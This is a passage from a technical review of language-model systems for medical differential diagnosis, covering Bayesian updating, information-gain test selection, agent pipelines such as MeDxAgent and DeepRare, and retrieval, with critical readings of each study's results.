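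A language model asked to fill in that table may enter a probability of zero, which would permanently eliminate a disease whenever the corresponding finding appeared. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked older models an everyday question rather than a diagnostic one, how likely nurses are to perform surgery, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered exactly 0% in all 420 trials.

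Even a calibrated probability can be hard to act on. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a low probability can mean either that the symptoms fit several diseases, which calls for more tests, or that the case is unlike those the model handles well, which calls for a doctor.

### Revising the list over several rounds

MEDDxAgent starts with little information, such as age, sex and main complaint, and repeats three steps:

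1. A model playing the doctor asks a simulated patient up to five questions, and the orchestrator adds the answers to the profile.
2. A retrieval agent searches for up to three keywords and summarises what it finds.
3. A diagnosis agent returns a ranked list of ten diseases, chosen from a set that the dataset supplies. On two of the three datasets, it also receives five similar patients with their diagnoses.

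In the published example, a nine-year-old girl is short of breath and has what the simulated patient describes as a whooping cough. The first list ranks whooping cough first and croup second. A later round reverses their order, and croup is the correct diagnosis.

Rose and colleagues tested 100 patients from each dataset. With GPT-4o as the backbone model, top-1 accuracy was:

| Setup | DDXPlus | iCraft-MD (skin disease) | RareBench |
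|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis agent, no questions | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| Diagnosis agent, five questions | 72% | 40% | 50% |
| Full system, one round | 74% | 52% | 51% |
| Full system, two rounds | 78% | 54% | 56% |
| Full system, three rounds | 86% | 54% | 50% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first five questions. Each later round brings up to five more answers, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of revising the list from the benefit of knowing more about the patient. When GPT-4o had the full profile from the start, adding similar patients as examples raised its DDXPlus accuracy from 69% to 96%. The DDXPlus patients are synthetic, so some of these examples may be near-copies of the patient being diagnosed.

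Results were usually worse when the orchestrator chose the order of the steps than when the order was fixed. With GPT-4o, accuracy on DDXPlus after three rounds was 81% when the orchestrator chose and 86% with the fixed order, which was also faster. The Llama models often kept asking questions when they could have searched for evidence or updated the list.

### Editing the case to test a diagnosis

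The counterfactual framework changes findings in the case and measures how the model's confidence responds. For each candidate disease, a specialist agent picks a group of findings that support it and rewrites the case with only those findings altered. It can negate, remove, replace, weaken or intensify them, or occasionally insert a new one. The model then diagnoses the edited case, and the system calculates the Counterfactual Probability Gap (CPG):

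CPG = |P(d | C) − P(d̂ | C′)|

C is the original case, C′ is the edited case, d is the original diagnosis, and d̂ is the model's diagnosis for the edited case. The agents are instructed to classify a finding as critical if the gap is above 0.2, supporting if it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and not discriminating if it is below 0.1.

In the published example, a man develops fluid in his lungs after bleeding in the brain. The generator lists acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), transfusion-related lung injury, and the correct diagnosis, neurogenic pulmonary oedema, in which a brain injury causes the fluid. Removing the pink, frothy secretions and the crackling breath sounds produces a gap of 0.434 for neurogenic oedema, so the agents class them as critical. But these findings are also common in ARDS. A large gap shows that the model's confidence in a disease depends on a finding, not that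 the finding distinguishes that disease from the alternatives.

The pulmonologist agent first chose ARDS, then switched after other agents pointed to the brain injury and the timing. By the last round, the neurosurgeon agent gave neurogenic oedema a probability of 0.996, while the radiologist agent still gave ARDS 0.986. Both ran on the same Llama model and had the same case, so at least one of these figures was badly wrong. The final judge chose neurogenic oedema.

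The formula also has a flaw, because d and d̂ can be different diseases. If the model is 60% confident of ARDS before the edit and 60% confident of heart failure after it, the gap is zero even though the diagnosis has changed completely. Similarly, in the published example, removing the normal heart findings changes the diagnosis from ARDS to oedema caused by the heart, but the gap is small, and one agent concludes that the evidence for ARDS doesn't discriminate. The framework uses a score of how different the two disease names are to choose which edits the agents see, but the agents still rely on the gap to interpret those edits.

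The framework had the highest average accuracy with all seven backbone models. With GPT-5 mini it reached 62.1%, compared with 58.1% for MDAgents and 52.0% for the best single-model prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B it reached 39.0%, compared with 35.4% for the best single-model prompt. Its lead over the best single-model prompt was not statistically significant with any of the seven models, and each dataset had only 50 to 100 test cases.

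In the ablation, removing the case edits lowered Llama's accuracy the most, from 43.3% to 23.3%. Removing the discussion, the specialist reports, the assigned roles or an independent clinician agent also lowered it. But the ablation used only 30 cases, so the largest drop is from 13 correct answers to 7. The full system scored 22.7% on a sample of 100 cases from the same dataset, which suggests that the 30 were unusually easy or that chance had a large effect on the results.

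The source of the probabilities also matters. For Llama, a program calculated them from the model's output. On that dataset, editing the evidence lowered confidence in 85.3% of the comparisons in which the diagnosis stayed the same. For DeepSeek-R1, when the team couldn't calculate the probabilities, it used the ones the model stated, and the figure was 50.4%.

### Reasoning from diseases back to symptoms

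*Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (Zhou, Lin et al., 2025) describes Dual-Inf, a system that generates a list of possible diagnoses and then checks it. One call to the model reads the patient's notes and lists diseases with reasons for each. A second call works backwards from those diseases to the symptoms and test results they typically cause. A third compares the results of both calls with the notes, deletes incorrect reasons and adds missing ones. Any disease with fewer than three supporting reasons then goes back to the first call for reconsideration, for up to five rounds.

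Zhou and colleagues tested Dual-Inf on a set of notes for which physicians had written an average of 4.6 possible diagnoses each. With GPT-4, its accuracy across the whole list was 53.3%, compared with 47.2% for self-consistency with five samples. Its accuracy on the reasons for the diagnoses was 44.6%, compared with 33.4%. Five rounds of Dual-Inf take about fifteen model calls, so extra computation could account for some of the gain.

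Requiring three reasons is a crude test of a diagnosis, because a single biopsy can settle a question that ten vague symptoms can't. The physicians gave an average of 3.1 reasons per disease, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so many of their entries probably had fewer than three. The backward step also runs on the same model as the first step, so any errors in the model's medical knowledge can affect both.

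### How failure appears in the record

A list that never changes is the easiest failure to spot. If pneumonia is still at 0.50 after the hypothetical patient is found to have no fever, the generator has not used the finding. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) gives its lowest mark to a model that doesn't revise its differential after important new evidence, or revises it in the wrong direction.

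A stable list can also result from poor questions. In an example from *MTDiag*, a patient has had a headache for three weeks. The model suspects migraine and asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history. It concludes that the patient has a tension headache and misses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The list looks consistent throughout because none of the questions could have pointed to that disease.

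*CLIMB* (2026) simulated 216 consultations with patients who had more than one disease. The model's opening diagnosis initially led an equally severe second diagnosis by 8 points, and by 16 points when the model stopped asking questions. In 46% of consultations, the second diagnosis had not appeared by then. A separate model call estimated these leads from the transcript without access to the model's hypotheses, so the gap grew because of the evidence the model had chosen to collect.

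Another warning sign is an abnormal finding that no disease on the list explains. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) describes a model that failed to act on important laboratory abnormalities in a patient with SIADH, a hormone disorder that lowers sodium in the blood, and never reached a diagnosis. An ordinary program can catch some of these cases by checking that every abnormal result is listed as evidence for or against some disease.

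Reasons written to fit the favoured diagnosis are harder to detect, because they can read well and cite real findings. Removing a cited finding and running the diagnosis again is a better test than reading the explanation. Bao and colleagues removed two pancreatic enzyme results from the records of patients with pancreatitis, and accuracy fell by 54 points. Removing any other source of information made no difference, so the diagnosis did depend on the right tests.

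They used the same method on the four cases in which Decision2Care was confident and wrong. In each, its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report, and removing that report corrected the diagnosis in three of the four. The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, and the system had never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. Adding one of the missing results didn't correct the diagnosis, but it lowered the system's confidence enough to send the case to a doctor.

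## Choosing the next question or test

Once each disease on the list has a probability, a system can compare possible next questions and tests. The usual method is to estimate how much each one would reduce uncertainty about which disease the patient has, then weigh that reduction against the cost of the question or test.

### How much a test is likely to tell

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a list of diseases with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, in units called bits:

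H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one disease is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With three diseases, the maximum is 1.58 bits. The invented patient with chest pain and no fever has probabilities of 0.23 for pneumonia, 0.55 for pulmonary embolism and 0.23 for pericarditis, which gives an entropy of about 1.45 bits. Before the doctor knew there was no fever, it was 1.49 bits. That finding changed the leading diagnosis but barely reduced the uncertainty.

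The expected information gain of a test is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result, with each possible result weighted by its probability:

gain = H − [P(+) × H₊ + P(−) × H₋]

H₊ and H₋ are the entropies after a positive and a negative result, with the list updated by Bayes' rule. *MedKGI* (2025) uses this formula to rank the symptoms it could ask about.

Suppose the choice is between a CT angiogram (a scan of the blood vessels in the lungs) and an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), with invented figures for both:

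| | CT angiogram | ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result in pneumonia | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a positive result in embolism | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a positive result in pericarditis | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Chance of a positive result in this patient | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Entropy after a positive result | 0.31 bits | 1.01 bits |
| Entropy after a negative result | 1.39 bits | 1.16 bits |
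| Expected gain | 0.61 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Price | $1,000 | $50 |

The scan provides more information, but the ECG provides about ten times as much per dollar. A system that ranks tests by information gained per dollar would rank the ECG first.

*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) divides by the logarithm of the price rather than the price itself, and by that rule the scan scores slightly higher. The paper's experiments gave every test the same cost, so they don't show which version works better.

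### When a missed disease can kill

Entropy doesn't account for how dangerous each disease is. Distinguishing pneumonia from pericarditis yields as many bits as distinguishing either from an embolism, although a missed embolism is far more likely to kill the patient. Entropy also doesn't measure whether a result would change the treatment, which is what matters to the doctor.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out when it would. Treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease exceeds a break-even point:

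threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here, benefit is the good that treatment does for someone with the disease, and harm is the damage it does to someone without it. If the benefit of treating an embolism is five times the harm of treating someone who doesn't have one, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17.

In the example, the probability of embolism would be 0.22 after a positive ECG and 0.65 after a negative one. Both are above 0.17, so the doctor should treat for embolism either way. A negative scan would lower the probability to 0.11, so only the scan could change the decision. (An ECG takes minutes and might reveal something else, so a real doctor would probably order both.)

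A test can also be pointless because the probability is already very low or very high. Pauker and Kassirer call the lower limit the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. Here they are about 0.01 and 0.66, if we ignore the scan's risks and price. Below 0.01, even a positive scan wouldn't justify treatment, and above 0.66, even a negative one wouldn't justify withholding it. MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* gives an example above the upper threshold, in which a patient with chest pain, breathlessness and a swollen, tender leg has a diagnosis that is 98% certain.

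These limits depend heavily on the ratio of treatment's benefit to its harm. If the benefit were ten times the harm, the break-even point would fall to 0.09, and a negative scan would no longer be enough to justify withholding treatment from this patient.

### Asking the model, or simulating the answers

No table lists how often every test is positive in every disease, so language-model systems approximate the calculation. The simplest approach is to tell the model to ask the most informative question and use whatever it picks. At the other extreme, the program that holds the probabilities in *MoBayes* also chooses each question by its expected information gain.

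*MedClarify* chooses its next question by simulating the answers to several candidates. Its model lists five diseases, writes questions that would separate the leading disease from each of the others, and adds one question aimed at diseases not on the list. For each question, it diagnoses the patient twice, once assuming the answer is yes and once assuming it is no. It then scores the question mostly on information gain, with smaller bonuses if the two answers point to different branches of medicine and for keeping the list broad.

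MedClarify gives yes and no answers equal weight, however likely each is. Suppose a finding occurs only in pericarditis, and the chest-pain patient has a 2% chance of having pericarditis. The true expected information gain from checking for the finding is about 0.04 bits, but equal weights make it 0.73, which is higher than the CT angiogram's. This could lead the system to favor questions about unlikely diagnoses.

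On 469 cases with most of the information hidden, MedClarify was 26.9 points more accurate than the same model answering immediately. It was 5.7 points more accurate than a version that asked follow-up questions without scoring them, so most of the gain came from asking questions. With GPT-5.1 on one of the three datasets, its lead over that version was 2.3 points.

ACTMED, the system from Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, has the model write several plausible results for each available test and estimate the probability of disease after each one. It picks the test whose results would move that probability furthest, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers object to using entropy because it can favor a test that confirms a mistake. A result that raises the probability of a disease from 0.05 to 0.40 is important, yet it increases the entropy. With exact probabilities, the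 two measures give the same average over all possible results, so the choice of measure matters only when the simulated results are inconsistent with the starting estimate, which is probably common with language models.

The team evaluated ACTMED with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on about 1,000 patients, allowing three tests per patient. On hepatitis C and diabetes, it was more accurate than the same model choosing tests directly, which tended to order the same few tests for everyone. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged its choices reasonable 94.5% of the time. But each task was to decide whether the patient had one particular disease, which is much easier than working through a differential.

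### Training two agents to order tests

A third approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many sequences of tests and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes LA-CDM, a pair of agents trained this way. The hypothesis agent names the most likely disease and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent reads this along with the patient's record, then either requests one test or makes the diagnosis.

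Both agents are the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different instructions and shared weights. Training rotates among three goals:

1. The hypothesis agent learns to name the recorded diagnosis from whatever results are available so far.
2. It learns to state its confidence accurately through a kind of bet. High confidence earns the most when the hypothesis is right and loses the most when it is wrong.
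3. The decision agent earns a fixed reward for a correct diagnosis and a fixed penalty for a wrong one, minus the price of its tests.

The prices come from the hospital's list, where a CT scan costs $1,306 and a complete blood count costs $71. The team scaled the prices so that ordering every test would exactly cancel the reward for a correct diagnosis.

The data are the 2,400 hospital patients with four abdominal diseases from Hager and colleagues' study, with a tenth of them held back for testing. Accuracy here is the average over the four diseases:

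| Setup | Accuracy | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| Two agents, untrained | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| One agent, trained without prices | 78.5% | $1,410 |
| Two agents, trained without prices | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| Two agents, trained with prices | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Trained model that receives every result | 92.8% | $3,793 |

Before training, splitting the work between two agents lowered accuracy by about ten points. After training, the pair was 3.8 points more accurate than the single agent. This gain may not come from dividing the work, because the hypothesis agent's training shows the shared model the correct diagnoses, and the single agent did not receive that training. The test set is also small, at about 240 patients.

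Adding prices saved about $130 per patient but lowered accuracy by one point. The agents also learned to make some sensible choices, such as usually ordering an ultrasound for a suspected inflamed gallbladder. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues made the blood count extremely expensive and retrained the system, use of the test fell from 19.2% of cases to 2.5%.

Like entropy, the reward doesn't account for some mistakes being worse than others, since it penalizes every wrong diagnosis equally. Gorry and Barnett's 1968 program had separate penalties for different mistakes, and a similar table could easily be added to this reward. A harder problem is that the agents can learn to skip some of the tests that the patients' doctors ordered, but they can't learn that a test the doctors didn't order would have been better.

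*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* rewards its agent for matching the examinations in the patient's record and penalises it for running too long. The reward for matching gives the agent more guidance at each step, but also teaches it to repeat the doctors' unnecessary tests.

### MeDxAgent and the value of its parts

*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger panel without any training. The system is unrelated to Rose and colleagues' similarly named MEDDxAgent. The paper also introduced MeDxBench, a set of 4,421 cases in 20 specialties, drawn from exam questions, vignettes and published case reports. More than half of its disease labels are rare conditions.

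A simulated patient answers only from the case description and says "I don't know" when the answer isn't there. The system has 20 turns and can stop early at 95% confidence. It can ask whether a test result exists, but it can't order tests, so the benchmark measures questioning but not resource use.

The baseline has one agent that asks questions and another that lists three diagnoses after each answer. The full system works like this:

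1. The questioning agent asks for age and sex first, and receives guidance on how to use its remaining turns.
2. A summariser turns the conversation so far into a short case description.
3. An evidence-gap agent lists important missing information, which the questioning agent uses to pick its next question.
4. From turn 10, nine specialist agents and a generalist each propose three diagnoses. The specialties are cardiology, pulmonology, gastroenterology, neurology, endocrinology, nephrology, rheumatology, haematology and dermatology. A selector reduces the 30 proposals to three, giving more weight to the relevant specialties instead of counting votes.
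5. A search of a biomedical knowledge base adds the three diseases that match the most symptoms.
6. A final selector chooses three diagnoses from both sources, and the questioning agent tries to distinguish between them.

Sanghvi and colleagues added these parts in stages, with GPT-4o as the backbone model. The averages give each of the five source datasets equal weight:

| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
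| Baseline | 47.1% |
| Guidance on remaining turns | 48.6% |
| Age and sex first | 49.8% |
| Both prompt changes | 51.7% |
| Both, with no early stopping | 51.6% |
| Both, separating the leading diagnoses from turn 2 | 34.7% |
| Both, separating them from turn 5 | 50.4% |
| Both, separating them from turn 10 | 52.8% |
| Turn 10 version with no early stopping | 52.8% |
| Turn 10 version plus summariser (free text) | 54.9% |
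| Turn 10 version plus summariser (fixed fields) | 54.6% |
| Turn 10 version plus specialists | 51.1% |
| Turn 10 version plus knowledge base | 51.7% |
| Turn 10 version plus evidence-gap agent | 50.6% |
| Full MeDxAgent | 57.4% |
| One model with the whole case | 66.8% |

An agent told from the second turn to ask questions that distinguish between its leading diagnoses does far worse than one that ignores those diagnoses. This is presumably because it has almost no information yet, anchors on poor guesses and uses its questions to test them. The same instruction helps slightly if given eight turns later.

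The specialists, the knowledge base and the evidence-gap agent each lowered accuracy when added alone. Sanghvi and colleagues found that repeated proposals from the specialists inflated the system's confidence and ended consultations too soon. But removing any one of the three from the full system also lowered accuracy, by 1.7 points for the specialists, 1.4 for the knowledge base and 1.9 for the evidence-gap agent. Removing the summariser, the part that least resembles a panel, lowered accuracy the most, by 3.0 points.

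The benefit mostly disappeared with other backbone models. The full system's lead over the baseline fell from 10.3 points with GPT-4o to between 2 and 3 with Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. Much of the remaining lead came from the better questioning. Averaged across datasets, the four added parts together contributed 4.6 points with GPT-4o, about 1 with Grok and nothing with DeepSeek. On the PubMed case reports, the full system scored more than 5 points below the baseline with both Grok and DeepSeek.

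The two systems also didn't use the same amount of compute. From turn 10, the full system makes about fifteen model calls per turn, while the baseline makes two. Nobody tested how well the baseline would do with the extra calls, for example by taking a vote among several diagnoses.

The published example also raises a doubt about the benchmark. Sanghvi and colleagues removed mentions of the correct diagnosis from the case descriptions, but the simulated patient in this example reports a history of both correct diagnoses, an immune-related liver mass and autoimmune pancreatitis. At turn 15, the system still ranked a related bile-duct disease first.

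### Deciding when to stop

MedClarify stops asking questions when the most likely disease has a probability above 0.97, when that disease leads the second by more than 0.85, or after ten turns. MoBayes also uses a probability threshold, but only after a minimum number of turns, because the early probabilities mostly reflect how common each disease is. If no disease has reached the threshold by the last turn, MoBayes gives no diagnosis.

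A fixed threshold works only if the probabilities are reasonably calibrated. *CaRT* (2025) instead trains a model to judge when a conversation contains enough information, which worked better than stopping after a fixed number of questions. ACTMED stops when no remaining test is likely to move its estimate far enough towards the point where the diagnosis would change. With GPT-4o and the strictest setting, it used an average of 1.0 to 2.3 tests per patient, depending on the disease, instead of three.

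Stopping too early can greatly reduce accuracy. Feng and colleagues took the cases in which a model had answered before the evidence was sufficient, and blocked any answer until it was. Accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 points across the nine models. No real system could use this rule, since it relies on annotations of when the evidence became sufficient, but the gain gives a sense of how much accuracy is lost by answering too soon.

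Sanghvi and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from removing early stopping, probably because the extra turns gave the system little new information. About 60% of the answers in MeDxBench were "I don't know", whereas each turn in Feng and colleagues' test revealed a new finding.

Feng and colleagues also built a version that could work in practice. One call to the model proposes a diagnosis, and a second call decides whether the evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives. The second call must quote the patient's record, and an ordinary program checks the quotations. The two calls, together with reference notes on easily confused diseases, raised accuracy by 12 to 51 points across five models. Removing the second call lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9 points on a sample of 200 cases.

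The 51-point gain came from Claude Opus 4.8, which had the opposite problem. It reached the end of 59.8% of cases without answering, which counted as a failure, and the checks reduced this to 8.4%. Simply instructing the model to answer after the last finding might have produced some of that gain.

Outside an exam, though, declining to answer is sometimes right. Handler and colleagues gave five leading models 191 adversarial questions written by physicians. On average, the models answered 78% of them when they should have asked for more information, declined, or referred the patient to a doctor. A stopping rule therefore needs to allow for "not enough information" as well as a diagnosis.

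### Redundant tests and repeated questions

The information gained by ordering many tests at once is not the sum of each test's expected gain. In one of ACTMED's hepatitis cases, two liver enzymes, AST and ALT, had expected gains of 0.316 and 0.172 at the start. Once the AST result was in, the expected gain from ALT fell to 0.014, because it would mostly have repeated the same information. Ordering more tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If twenty independent tests each have a 5% false-positive rate, a healthy person has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result.

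*MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how models go wrong when they order tests over several turns. Some orders had no clear connection to the diseases the model was considering. Models also lost track of which tests they had already ordered, and either kept a diagnosis despite contrary results or switched to an unrelated one. A running list of every test and result is an easy way to keep track of orders, and a program can reject an exact repeat before it reaches the patient, though a reworded question is harder to catch.

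Hsu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 32,681 examples of diagnosis over several turns. A clinician reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model was which. The share of tests judged redundant fell from 49.1% to 18.4%, and the share judged appropriate rose from 39.9% to 66.5%. For OpenAI's o3-mini, a general-purpose model, 35.8% of tests on the same cases were redundant.

The choice of training examples mattered greatly. Hsu and colleagues first tried ideal sequences reconstructed from case reports, in which every test was available and every result was useful. The model learned the format but was no more accurate, and it often got stuck when a test was unavailable. The examples that worked came from stronger models working through the cases themselves, with missing results and changes of direction left in.

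## Retrieving medical evidence

Retrieval gives a system facts about diseases to add to what it learns about the patient from questions and tests. A program searches a collection of documents or records and adds what it finds to an agent's instructions, so the model doesn't have to rely only on its training. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### From a case to a few passages

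A retrieval query can be built from the case or from a hypothesis. For the invented patient with chest pain and no fever, a query built from the case would list the findings and could return material on any disease consistent with them. A query built from the hypothesis of pulmonary embolism would return more detail about that disease, but probably little about the alternatives.

Some systems write search queries meant to distinguish between candidate diagnoses. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a single query about what distinguishes all the candidates, with instructions that discourage listing their names. In *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026), a model describes the likely diagnosis and its closest mimic, and the search ranks passages about the mimic lower. If the mimic is actually the correct diagnosis, this could lower the ranking of the evidence the model needs.

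The search itself can match keywords or meanings. A search by meaning turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers (embeddings) and compares them, so "breathless" can match "dyspnoea". Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested both methods and a combination that scores each passage by its positions r₁ and r₂ in the two rankings:

score = 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

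A passage in third place in both rankings scores 0.0317, which narrowly beats one in first and tenth place (0.0307).

A system can also search a knowledge graph, a network of medical concepts joined by labelled links. It looks for short paths between a finding and a disease, which can connect facts that don't appear together in any single passage. Many of these paths are medically irrelevant, so the system needs a way to filter them out.

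After the search, a slower model often reads the query alongside each of the top passages and reorders them. The orchestrator then passes the best few to the agents, in full or as summaries.

Ordinary retrieval pipelines miss much of the relevant evidence. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked the results of a typical pipeline on 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together, the passages contained 40.7% of the facts that a good answer needed.

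### Guidelines, papers, past cases and ontologies

| Source | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | Agreed diagnostic criteria and advice on tests | Patchy coverage of rare diseases, and can go out of date between revisions |
| Research papers | New findings and unusual presentations | Uneven quality, and most have no bearing on the patient |
| Similar past cases | Whole patterns of findings with a recorded diagnosis | Can repeat old misdiagnoses or contain the test case itself |
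| Disease ontologies | Standard names and a list of findings for each disease | Short entries for many rare diseases, and little context |

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is an organised vocabulary of more than 18,000 terms for abnormalities, which its curators link to the diseases that cause them. These terms make patients easy to compare, but *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) points out that a list of them omits tissue results, exposures, lifestyle and earlier treatment.

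Combining sources seems safer than relying on one. In tests by Kim and colleagues with two Llama models, only a mixed collection improved results on every type of question. Searching only Wikipedia or only medical references lowered accuracy on difficult published cases.

### Before or after the first list

Retrieval before questioning begins can add diseases that the model wouldn't have considered. *DynamicDx* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) tested this on 71 consultations that start from a video of a neurological patient. When the models had seen only the video, the true cause was missing from at least 84% of their lists. A model then converted the described movement into Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms, searched the literature and added possible causes to the list before questioning began. With these additions, the diagnosing model was more accurate and ordered tests closer to those the patients'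 doctors had documented. Because a longer list can help by itself, the study also included a control that added causes retrieved for an unrelated case.

Retrieval after the first list of diagnoses is better for checking details, such as whether a disease can occur without a fever, but errors in the list carry over into the search. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, a model's initial reasoning pointed to parvovirus infection in a child, so the search returned evidence about it and missed the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. A sensible design searches from the patient's findings first, then again for each candidate diagnosis, including the less likely ones.

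### DeepRare

DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases, searches at both points. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, and the version that *Nature* published in February 2026 reports results on 2,919 diseases. A central model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, acts as orchestrator and keeps a shared record. Around it are six agents, which mostly wrap existing tools:

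1. The phenotype extractor converts the doctor's notes into HPO terms.
2. The knowledge searcher looks up those terms on the web, in medical papers and in rare-disease databases. The case searcher finds the 50 most similar patients in a bank of 67,795 and re-ranks them. A small model discards irrelevant results.
3. The phenotype analyser collects suggestions from two older diagnostic programs and from a language model working without retrieval.
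4. The central model writes a first list. If the patient has had genetic sequencing, the genotype analyser runs Exomiser, a program that ranks gene variants, and the central model revises the list.
5. The disease normaliser matches each name to a standard database, and the knowledge searcher looks up each disease.
6. The central model reviews its list against this new evidence. If it rules out every disease, the process starts again with a deeper search.
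7. The central model writes an explanation with links, and a program removes any links that don't work.

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on 6,563 cases from nine datasets, including research papers, case reports and hospital records from the US, Germany and China. Using HPO terms without genetic data, it averaged 57.2% top-1 accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning came second with 33.4%, ahead of the panel system MDAgents and of a DeepSeek model with ordinary web search. DeepRare's accuracy fell to 29% on MIMIC-IV hospital records. Even that test may have left out some harder diseases, because the team used ICD codes to find rare cases, and *MIMIC-RD* (2026) notes that over half of the codes in Orphanet, a rare-disease database, have no direct ICD equivalent.

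Adding genetic data raised DeepRare's accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1% on 168 sequenced patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser alone. On 162 patients from a children's hospital in Hunan, DeepRare scored 63.6% and Exomiser 58.0%. Since DeepRare runs Exomiser internally, these gaps show what the rest of the system adds.

The comparison with doctors used 163 Xinhua cases and five physicians, each with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases. Both sides received only the HPO terms, so the physicians never saw the patients or the original notes, though they could use search engines. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians. It included the correct disease in its top five in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the physicians, who could list fewer than five diseases if they felt confident. DeepRare's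 case bank held 4,845 earlier cases from the same hospital, which the physicians presumably couldn't search.

On five public datasets, DeepRare raised the accuracy of its backbone model, GPT-4o, from 26.1% alone to 54.7% inside the system. But the lone model had no case bank, disease databases or diagnostic programs, so most of this gain could come from better information rather than from dividing the work among agents. A fair test would give a single model the same tools. Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving similar cases helped most on datasets with many comparable patients, while web knowledge and the review step mattered more on other datasets.

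Some of the gain could also come from leakage. The team removed identical cases from the case bank, but a web search could still find the paper that a test case came from. Li, Guo and colleagues guarded against this by removing the source article and near-duplicates from their search results, and in a stricter test they removed every record that named the diagnosis. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) warns that ontologies can also inflate scores when the published reports behind their entries overlap with the test cases, even if the system never sees the case text.

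To check DeepRare's references, ten rare-disease physicians reviewed 180 cases, with three physicians per case. On average, they judged 95.4% of the references accurate, meaning reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis. The errors were either invented web addresses or references about the wrong disease, cited because the diagnosis was wrong. The published abstract describes the result as agreement on DeepRare's "reasoning chains", which overstates it, because a paper can be real and relevant without supporting the sentence that cites it.

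Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's top five diagnoses did not include the correct disease. In 41%, DeepRare had weighed the findings incorrectly, for example by emphasising a nonspecific antibody over a very low enzyme level that pointed to the correct disease. In another 38.5%, it had chosen a disease that looks almost the same as the correct one. Misuse of retrieved evidence accounted for only 2.5%. Retrieving more documents probably wouldn't fix most of these errors, though a genetic test could distinguish some of the similar diseases.

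DeepRare is available to doctors as a web application, but BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) says its clinical impact "remains to be proven".

### MedCoRAG

MedCoRAG covers 13 liver diseases and retrieves evidence only after it has a list. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MedCoRAG*, describe this process:

1. A model extracts the abnormal findings, matches them to UMLS (a large medical vocabulary and knowledge graph) and lists up to four diagnoses.
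2. For each diagnosis, the system combines the disease name with the findings and searches 38 liver guidelines. It retrieves eight passages and keeps the best four after re-ranking.
3. It searches the graph for paths of up to three links between each finding and the disease. A model keeps only the paths that make sense given the patient's record and the guidelines.
4. A router agent judges whether the case is simple or complex. A generalist agent diagnoses simple cases directly from this evidence.
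5. For complex cases, the system calls in relevant specialist agents. Each one supports, opposes or stays neutral on a diagnosis, and declares the evidence sufficient or insufficient.
6. If more than half declare it insufficient, the agents write new queries about what is missing and the search runs again, for up to three rounds.
7. The generalist agent picks the final diagnosis.

In step 6, a panel can vote that it lacks evidence instead of arguing from whatever it has. However, the new search gathers evidence only about the diseases already on the list, so it can't help if all four are wrong.

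The team built 3,470 cases from MIMIC-IV and used 30% of them for testing. MIMIC-IV's tables don't read like case histories, so a language model wrote the narratives, which may have made the cases tidier than real notes. The specialists run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that the team trained on examples from the much larger Qwen3-Max. Results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged across the diseases according to how common they were:

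| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full MedCoRAG | 79.1 |
| Without training from the larger model | 74.5 |
| Without the knowledge graph | 73.8 |
| Without guidelines | 73.4 |
| Without the panel | 69.7 |
| Without the panel or the training | 69.9 |
| Without the graph or guidelines | 67.9 |
| Without the graph, guidelines or panel | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, one large model | 77.6 |

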